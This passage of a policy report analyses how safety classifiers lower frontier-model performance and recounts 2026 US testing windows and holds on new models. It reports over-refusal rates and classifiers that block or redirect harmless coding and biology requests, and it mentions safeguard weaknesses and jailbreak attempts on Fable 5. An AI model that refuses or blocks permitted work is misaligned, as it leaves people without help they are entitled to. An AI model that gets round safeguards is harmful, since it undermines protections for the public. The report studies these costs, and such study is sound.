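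Professionals may face more refusals than the general tests suggest. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* examines small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, which matters to courts and prosecutors with confidential files. The models refused more when told they were working in a criminal-law setting. The paper cites a similar result in cybersecurity, where explicit authorisation increased refusals. A prosecutor who explains why a question is legitimate may therefore be less likely to get an answer.

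Anthropic publishes how often its own models refuse harmless requests and how often they respond safely to harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 in seven languages and 16 subject areas. Without special instructions, the model refused none of the harmless requests and responded safely to 94.67% of the harmful ones. With the instructions that Claude.ai adds to every conversation, it refused 0.34% of the harmless requests and responded safely to 99.53% of the harmful ones. The instructions made the model considerably safer but led it to refuse about one in every 300 harmless requests.

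These tests left out the classifiers that Anthropic runs in its products, so customers may see higher refusal rates than the 0% and 0.34% measured for the model alone.

### Losses that an average hides

Safety filters can greatly affect a model's score on one benchmark while barely changing its overall score. Vals AI, an independent company that evaluates models, scored Fable 5 twice. In the first version, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any question that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. In the second, every blocked question counted as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

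The overall index covers many kinds of economically useful work, most of which the classifiers don't affect. A company that wants help with spreadsheets would lose almost nothing, while one that does laboratory research could lose much of the model's value. The loss also depends on the user's software. If it sends blocked requests to the older model, a scientist still gets fairly good answers, and otherwise gets refusals.

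On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the older model was also used. The two groups contained different tasks, and the diverted ones may have been harder, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of switching models.

The clearest comparison is between two Anthropic models from September, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. They have identical parameters, but Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of 66 technical tasks including some in computational biology, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a loss of 5.1 points, or 8.4% of the higher score. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so a real difference is likely but its size is uncertain.

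Long tasks give a classifier many chances to interfere. In another of Anthropic's tests, in which the model rebuilds whole programs, a fallback model handled under 1% of the steps, but 72% of the attempts included at least one such step. Probability alone could explain a gap that large, since a 250-step task with an independent 0.5% chance of a block at each step would have a 71% chance of at least one. A refusal rate measured on single questions is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI agent will be blocked during a day's work.

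The classifiers intervened so consistently on cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic considers Fable 5.1 no better at them than Opus 4.8. Much of that loss is deliberate, because the classifiers are meant to keep attack skills from the public. But society also loses the defensive work that they block. A benchmark of hacking ability can't measure the two losses separately, because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills.

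### The missing comparison

No published study compares the same frontier model with and without a measure that a law requires. The comparison between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 comes closest, but Anthropic designed their safeguards under its own policies. Its compliance framework covers California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, both of which let developers choose many of their own protections. If Anthropic would have used the same classifiers without those rules, the 5.1-point loss is part of the alignment tax, but regulation did not cause it.

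The two models have also had the same safety training, so comparing them shows only what the filters do. Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions without safeguards in some safety tests. It could also run them through its ordinary capability tests and publish the difference.

A useful study would need to compare three versions of one model, one with no safeguard, one with the safeguard the developer would choose without the law, and one with the safeguard the law requires. Suppose they score 80, 78 and 77 on the same test. The alignment tax, or total drop in score, is three points, but the law accounts for only one. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison in fields such as biology and computer security, and count refusals of harmless requests separately.

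Academic researchers can rarely measure how safety training and filters affect frontier models, because they lack access to unreleased versions of those models. Huang and colleagues worked with 32-billion-parameter models that anyone can download, and the 2022 results give good reason to doubt that performance losses stay the same as models grow. Developers have the necessary models but may not want to publish results showing that a safeguard weakens their product, or that they have chosen not to use one that barely affects performance.

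Governments have made little visible use of this research. The European Commission's 2021 and 2025 estimates covered compliance spending, not lost performance, and the first came out before any of these studies. Britain's 2023 white paper and the American order of December 2025 relied on assertion. California's legislative staff used a technical result in 2024, but to decide who should be responsible for modified models. China's regulator is in the best position to study the loss of performance because it can see companies' over-refusal results. A less prominent official paper in one of the four jurisdictions may cite this research, but there is no sign that it influenced any of these decisions.

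## The American testing window cut from 90 days to 30, May and June 2026

In spring 2026 the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's reporting duty on its first day, drafted its own plan for testing frontier models before release. It did so because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April that could find software flaws and write attacks to exploit them, mostly without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

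Anthropic restricted the model to eleven partner organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that maintain important software. It held back general sale so that these organisations could repair their systems first. It was also discussing the model with American officials. Soon afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the danger, according to O'Brien (2026), *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

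The White House could not agree on a response. LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, passes on a Politico report of three camps:

- David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until March and still advised him, wanted as little regulation as possible.
- Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, which foreign adversaries might turn into weapons.
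- Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily.

In May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Wiles publicly rebuked him. Departments also competed to lead the testing. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep that role, but the intelligence agencies wanted it too, and Bessent was already running much of the response to Mythos.

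Some of the pressure for testing came from Trump's supporters. Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others signed a letter asking Trump to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. A former federal official told CyberScoop that the administration's early rhetoric against guardrails had left it without a good way to describe what it now wanted to do.

### The May draft

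The draft order would have set up a voluntary scheme. A developer could give the government access to its most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as banks or software companies that would use them to find and fix flaws. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked text, which states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

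Some news reports made the plan sound stricter. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the White House had asked for "at least 90 days" in a version it shared with companies on 19 May, and Quartz (2026) wrote that the order would have required developers to give access. Either the text changed in the last two days or these reports were wrong. The difference is large, because officials could finish in a week under "up to 90 days" but not under "at least 90 days".

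Several large developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, already had agreements with CAISI for testing before release. The draft would have brought in more agencies and deeper tests. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, the same former official said the companies had done a lot of "hand holding" in earlier tests and had explained what they expected their models to do. Agencies now felt ready to examine a model themselves.

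### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the heads of the largest AI companies to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It called the ceremony off about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) gives this timeline. Trump told reporters that he had not liked "certain aspects" of the order. He said that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead.

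All the main accounts agree that Sacks intervened. According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which summarises reports from The Washington Post and Politico, officials had briefed Sacks on the draft and he had at first signalled he could accept it. He began to raise objections late on Wednesday, and on Thursday morning he called Trump without telling the staff.

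Accounts conflict on who else tried to persuade the president. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied helping to stop the order and said that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg's conversation came afterwards, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Semafor reports that Musk and others appealed less directly, through officials at the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff. The matter remains unsettled because these accounts rest largely on anonymous sources and both men had reason to deny blocking a safety measure.

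Sacks reportedly argued that the scheme was unnecessary because companies were already cooperating with the government, and that a review could slow American developers and help China catch up. He also reportedly argued that a voluntary scheme could become a licence in practice, and that a later president could make it compulsory. Earlier that month he had said on his podcast that approval before release solved "a problem that didn't really exist", because developers were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. He accepted that the danger from such models was real.

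His argument about existing restraint was true of Anthropic in April, but it depended on every developer that reached the same level making the same choice. GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and AISI, and OpenAI had already released it to a wider group of users.

Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary scheme, while other companies, unnamed in the reports, had pushed to cut the window to 14 days. One industry source asked Axios whether a developer could share a model with allied governments for their own tests while American agencies had it. The question became a practical problem for Britain in September.

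Delay was one of several explanations for the cancellation. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", and Politico reported that some chief executives could not attend the ceremony and would have sent deputies. There were also doubts about giving the Treasury a leading role in cybersecurity, which other agencies usually handle.

### What Trump signed on 2 June

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off a framework forever. Officials worked through the weekend. Trump approved a 30-day version on the night of Monday 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

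The testing scheme is in Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
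2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that level.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners. The two sides have to protect the developer's secrets and the model itself.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get early access.

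The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though many news reports described the window as 30 days before public release. If a developer hands over a model on 1 September and the government uses all 30 days, partners can have it on 1 October. If they then need another month to repair their systems, the public gets the model at the end of October, about 60 days after the process began. The order doesn't limit how long this partner stage lasts. It also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered, or for officials to agree on the partners. A developer could therefore wait more than 30 days even if everyone followed the order.

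Almost all of the May draft survived.

| Subject | Draft, May 2026 | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's part in consultation | Through the director of NIST, its standards agency | Through the secretary of commerce, acting through the director of NIST |
| Participation | Voluntary | Unchanged |
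| Who sets the threshold | Director of the NSA, using a classified benchmark | Unchanged |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government together | Unchanged |
| Compulsory licensing | Section 3 does not authorise it | Unchanged, word for word |
| Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws | Yes | Unchanged |

The other differences are minor wording changes. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, also says the two notable changes are the window and the commerce secretary's role. Its managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that Sacks may have won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war", because Trump then signed practically the same document.

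Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) gives Sacks more credit. Its source said Sacks secured the 30-day window and kept the scheme voluntary when some officials wanted to make it compulsory. The source also said he and Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, pushed for the language against licensing. But the leaked draft was already voluntary and contained that language, so Sacks may have won those points in earlier negotiations. The change after 21 May was the shorter window.

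The ban on licensing covers only what Section 3 authorises and leaves any other legal powers alone. The administration also gave up little by including it, because, as Just Security points out, it could not lawfully have created a licence without an existing law to support it or a new one from Congress. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that a voluntary scheme with wide participation can become an expected standard, with informal pressure on companies that stay out. By 26 June, after the government had restricted two new models, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime.

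Secrecy makes the scheme harder to judge. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will be covered. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside check. The Federation proposes bringing in independent research centres as assessors, which it acknowledges would take more time.

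### The case for 30 days

A voluntary scheme works only if developers join it. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that a company that takes part in a 90-day review releases its model later than one that doesn't. With a shorter window, developers have less to gain by staying out.

MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that 30 days would let developers comply "without delaying new model releases". That is plausible if a developer has a nearly finished model a month before launch. Anthropic had a usable version of Mythos well before the April announcement, since its partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Three months before launch, a developer may have only an early version, and tests of it might miss what the finished model can do.

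A long window can also harm defence. The government's exclusive access comes before the partners' access, so the companies that maintain browsers and operating systems have to wait. If Anthropic had offered Mythos under the May draft and officials had used all 90 days, the partners might have started their repairs up to three months later. Meanwhile, other developers, including foreign ones that ignored the scheme, would have been approaching the same capability.

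A longer window doesn't necessarily mean more testing, either. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that developers recently released six models in three months, and doubt that CAISI could review so many. Suppose 20 testers receive two covered models a month. With 30-day reviews, two models are under test at any time, and each gets ten testers for one month. With 90-day reviews, six are under test, and each gets three or four testers for three months. Either way, each model gets ten months of one tester's work. Hiring more testers would increase that amount.

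### The case for 90 days

Agencies may need time to install a model on secure computers and check whether an apparent software flaw is real. Someone then has to write a repair and make sure it doesn't break anything else. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it withheld details of many flaws the model had found because nobody had fixed them yet, and it warned that defending the world's software might take years. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the review might be too short to identify the risks.

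Developers also don't submit models at a steady rate. If three submitted models in the same week, a small team with 30 days would have to test all three at once, while a team with 90 days could test them in turn. Because 90 days was a maximum, officials could have finished with a harmless model early, so the longer limit would have delayed a developer further only when officials used the extra time. Developers had no guarantee, though, that officials would hurry.

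The need for repairs is the best of these arguments, but it supports a longer wait before public release more than it supports 90 days of exclusive government access. Most of the people who can repair a browser or a bank's software work for the companies that would be waiting for access. A better design for repairs would give the government a short period of exclusive access, then give the partners access for a longer period before the public launch. The signed order allows this but does not set the length of the second period.

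### Where the numbers came from

No published evidence supports 14, 30 or 90 days. Neither version of the order explains its figure, and the White House released no estimate of how long testing takes or how much a delay costs. The reports of the 14-day request don't say why the companies chose that number. Sacks said 30 days would cause no delay, but he gave no release schedules or other data. Supporters of a longer window also never showed what agencies would find in the second and third months.

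CAISI and the developers probably had some useful evidence. CAISI had tested models before release since 2024 and could have published how many days each test took and when its testers found each serious problem. The industry's proposed cut would look reasonable if testers found nine out of ten of these problems in the first two weeks, but dangerous if important ones kept appearing after day 30. Developers could have supplied the dates their models were otherwise ready to launch.

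### How much the complaint about delay changed

The complaint about delay very probably led to the cut from 90 days to 30. WIRED's sources say that Sacks and AI companies had warned that 90 days would be too burdensome, and that Trump agreed to sign because he felt there was enough industry support for 30. Sacks said publicly that the change mattered because it reduced delay. The text is also evidence of this, since critics had objected to the Treasury's role and to the risk of a disguised licensing requirement too, but the provisions on those subjects did not change.

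It is less clear that the 90-day window was Trump's main reason for refusing in May. If he disliked regulation in general, as Axios' source said, a shorter window may have been the easiest concession to make before he signed an order he had publicly rejected. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the cut as a probable compromise between officials worried about national security and those more sympathetic to the industry. Thirty days was still more than twice what some companies had asked for.

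The cut also changed no legal duty, since the May draft already left developers free to offer 30 days or none. The lower maximum mainly reduced how much time officials could expect a cooperative company to give, which matters when the same government buys the company's products and can make trouble for it in other ways. CSIS doubted that the order would make much practical difference, since most major developers already let CAISI test their models.

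OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publicly welcomed the signed order, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "gets the balance right". Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, also approved, but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

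## American holds on new models, June to December 2026

The order Trump signed on 2 June let developers decide whether to share a new model with the government. Ten days later, before officials had set up the testing process, the Commerce Department used its power over exports against two Anthropic models already on sale. The White House then asked OpenAI to hold back a third model.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) |
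|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdraws both models | |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for some American organisations | OpenAI opens a preview for about 20 approved customers |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new safeguard classifier | |
| 9 July | | OpenAI releases the model to the public |

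### Two models go offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, as do the 5.1 versions that followed. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

The government's directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Export controls normally limit the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, but this directive barred every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

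The government's letter did not explain the security concern. The letter came after Amazon researchers reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity misuse. Anthropic repeated the researchers' tests on other models and found that weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same things (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers little that they could not get from other models.

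Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but some outside experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the ban, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

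Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be using. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that are impossible to get around, so recalling models over narrow weaknesses would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. The government could vet a few organisations but not the general public, which helps explain why the model with fewer safeguards returned first. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. His letter suggests that security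 work, rather than complaints about the cost of the controls, persuaded officials to ease them.

Anthropic subscribers lost most of an introductory offer. The company had planned to include Fable 5 in their plans at no extra charge until 22 June, but the model was offline for the last ten days of that period. For one week after it came back, subscribers could use up to half of their plan's usage limit on it.

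Other companies also had to consider new compliance costs. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality.

### The new classifier

During the ban, Anthropic worked with the government on a new safeguard classifier aimed at the reported weakness. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had forced the model off the market when it was using the old safeguards.

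The new classifier made Fable 5 less useful to programmers. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to Opus 4.8. For example, a programmer trying to fix a login page might ask why it crashes when someone enters a very long password. Because the question resembles a search for a security flaw, the classifier might send it to the weaker model.

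This is the clearest case from 2021 to 2026 of a model losing performance after state action. The classifier targets the behaviour that led to the directive, and the government lifted the controls on the day Anthropic announced the classifier. Anthropic did not say the government had required it, and the company might have repaired the weakness anyway. But Anthropic considered the exposed behaviour routine defensive work, so without the ban it would have had little reason to accept more false alarms to block that behaviour.

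### Filters that Anthropic chose itself

Users were already complaining about Fable 5's filters before the ban. At launch, the filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers). Anthropic set the cybersecurity filters to block some requests that were probably harmless. It called this a "safety margin" and made it much larger than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic, the launch filters together intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

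That average hides large differences between subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in an outside test at launch, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. The model still scored 53%, the highest result recorded up to then.

Anthropic did not tell users when one of the launch filters intervened. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible filter takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to show users whenever the filter intervened. Customers cannot measure how much a hidden filter reduces performance, because they don't know which answers it has affected.

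The biology filter was the broadest, blocking almost all biology questions at launch so that Anthropic could release the model for everything else. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the public release by weeks or months.

On 7 August Anthropic introduced a narrower version of the filter, which reduced biology-related redirections by about 85% in its tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Anthropic still redirected requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

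The June directive did not cause these losses. Anthropic had announced the broad filters three days earlier, and Anthropic itself later narrowed the biology filter. Officials' concerns may have influenced the launch design, since Anthropic had been working with the government for weeks, but no known order required the filters.

### What a redirected request costs

A simple formula gives the loss from false alarms. Suppose Fable 5 has an average score of *F*, Opus 4.8 has an average score of *O*, and the classifiers redirect a share *f* of harmless tasks. The expected score is then:

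(1 − *f*) × *F* + *f* × *O* = *F* − *f* × (*F* − *O*)

The loss is therefore *f* times the gap between the two models. The gap is 11.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, where Anthropic reported 80.3% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic did not say how many harmless coding requests the classifiers redirect. Its 5% ceiling for sessions at launch can serve as an illustration, although it includes requests that the classifiers correctly blocked, and one session can contain many tasks. If 5% of harmless coding requests were redirected, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 11.1, or about 0.6 points.

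Only part of that loss would be due to the government. If false alarms rose from 3% to 5% of tasks when the new classifier arrived, the increase would account for 0.02 × 11.1, or about 0.2 points, of the loss. The real increase is unknown because Anthropic wrote only that false alarms had become more frequent.

The loss is larger when a flagged request gets no answer. Anthropic's own apps pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8, but companies that connect their software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they have opted into the fallback, according to LLM Stats. A refusal scores zero, so the loss is *f* × *F*. The figures below use invented shares and Anthropic's scores.

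| Customer | Share of harmless tasks flagged | Result of a flag | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer doing general work | 5% | Opus 4.8 answers | 0.6 points |
| Programmer whose work often resembles security research | 60% | Opus 4.8 answers | 6.7 points |
| Company that has not turned on the fallback | 5% | Refusal | 4.0 points |

These figures are based on the assumption that flagged tasks are typical of the whole test. Anthropic found that Fable 5's lead grows as tasks become longer and more complex, so the loss will be larger if the classifiers mostly interrupt those tasks.

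Programmers and their employers bear most of this loss, especially when they work on logins, networks or other security-related code. Anthropic may lose some of their business. Organisations with access to Mythos 5 can avoid most of the problem, which gives them an advantage over competitors that the government and Anthropic have not approved.

Users lose less capability from a redirected request when the fallback model improves. By August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to a newer model, Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 outscored Fable 5 on two tests of office work and one of reasoning about images and text. Users redirected to Opus 5 may therefore lose no capability on that kind of work.

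### OpenAI's staged launch

The main drawback for OpenAI was delay. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

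OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. OpenAI suggested customers, and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. If so, the request delayed the public launch by the full 13 days. But OpenAI said its staff would spend another two weeks testing the model by attacking it before general release. If OpenAI would have waited for those tests anyway, the government caused little of the delay. Altman's planned date makes that less likely, and the company may have planned the tests to use the extra time.

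OpenAI did not think GPT-5.6 had reached the company's "critical" level of cyber risk. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI accepted the staged launch as the best way to reach the public within weeks, but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

### The dispute over licensing

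The administration finalised its testing framework in August, after both models had been released to the public, but did not publish it. On 13 October, Conner listed questions that were still open, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the government had no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, and proposed that NIST write them. Without public criteria, a company that the government leaves out cannot tell whether it was unqualified or out of favour.

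Several critics said the government had created a licensing system without admitting it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called it "informal" licensing with no consistent rules or clear limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, described it as a "backdoor licensing regime" built from older legal powers. Representative Lori Trahan complained that political appointees were deciding company by company who could use new models.

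The White House rejected the charge. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios' *Scoop* in a statement, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited the June order's language against compulsory licensing.

The denial is accurate about OpenAI's legal position, since the company agreed to a request, but it does not fit Anthropic's, because the directive was binding. The order's language does not settle the matter, because the Commerce Department acted under export controls rather than the order.

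The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, argues that the directive to Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's models off the market, so it would have had good reason to agree to a request. The argument is persuasive, although a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the ban.

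As with China's filing process, the useful test is whether a company can sell its product before officials are satisfied. Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 during the ban. OpenAI probably could have launched GPT-5.6 legally, but it acted as if it needed approval. So the critics are right about how the government treated these two companies in June. It is harder to say whether the secret framework has since made approval a general requirement.

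Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and suggests that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models. Safeguards would include mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Mark Pincus, an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, also supports clear regulation but told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

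David Sacks objected to the restrictions themselves. After the request to OpenAI, he wrote that Trump had been right to choose a pro-innovation strategy in the race with China, and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." He did not estimate how much harm the holds would do. Sacks also blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming Washington about Mythos in April, but conceded that there was "some truth" in the warning about its cyber capabilities.

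In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton also oversees the NSA. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei also reported on 6 December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them or give dates. If those models include any other than the three in June, the public record understates how often the government has intervened.

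### The case for the holds

Officials had good reason to worry about models of this kind. In June, allied intelligence agencies said in a statement that serious AI-powered cyber threats were months away, not years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Developers soon had similar concerns about their own products. In September, OpenAI decided to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first because the model had reached the company's critical threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

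Fable 5's safeguards were also imperfect. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a programme that paid outsiders to find faults produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a way around a whole class of protections. But Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Officials who then learned of another weakness could not know immediately whether it was minor. Going without a model for a few weeks does limited harm compared with a successful attack on a hospital or power grid, which could do irreversible damage.

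This argument supports the hold on GPT-5.6 better than the one on Fable 5. OpenAI had not yet put its model on general sale, and selected customers could use it while CAISI finished testing. The directive to Anthropic took effect at once, cut off American users as well as foreign ones, and was based on findings that Anthropic could reproduce with weaker models. The government could have asked Anthropic for a quick technical review before ordering it to cut anyone off.

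### The pause in cryptography research

The next hold became public in December but had begun earlier. It applied to research, not the release of a finished model. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The government asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

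Accounts differ on how fully the companies complied. Sources told Reuters that all three had paused, according to the Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's work had effectively stopped in November. VandeHei could not find out whether every company had agreed.

The NSA was also considering longer-lasting restrictions, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, a first look for the agency at any significant discovery, and limits on what commercial AI users can do. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances would be a particular problem for companies with foreign researchers, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues. One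 source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results.

Altman supported the government this time, though his company had objected to the process for GPT-5.6. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide how companies do it and who sees the results. The security expert Christopher Soghoian disagreed, arguing that foreign companies would continue the research and that no government can keep a monopoly on mathematics.

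The only published figure for how far the pause set Anthropic back comes from an anonymous source, who told Reuters that the company had lost nearly two months. The source compared this with estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates refer to the general ability of models, whereas the pause affected only cryptography research, so it does not reduce America's overall lead by two months. The pause could still harm defenders, who need to know which systems are weak before they can replace them.

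On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the government. The companies said the discoveries were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. They planned to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

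The companies did not mention the pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This reads as an indirect objection to a pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Like Fable 5's coding classifier, these safeguards could block harmless work, such as an engineer checking a company's own encryption. The companies did not say how often they expected that to happen.

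## What delay costs a developer or a country

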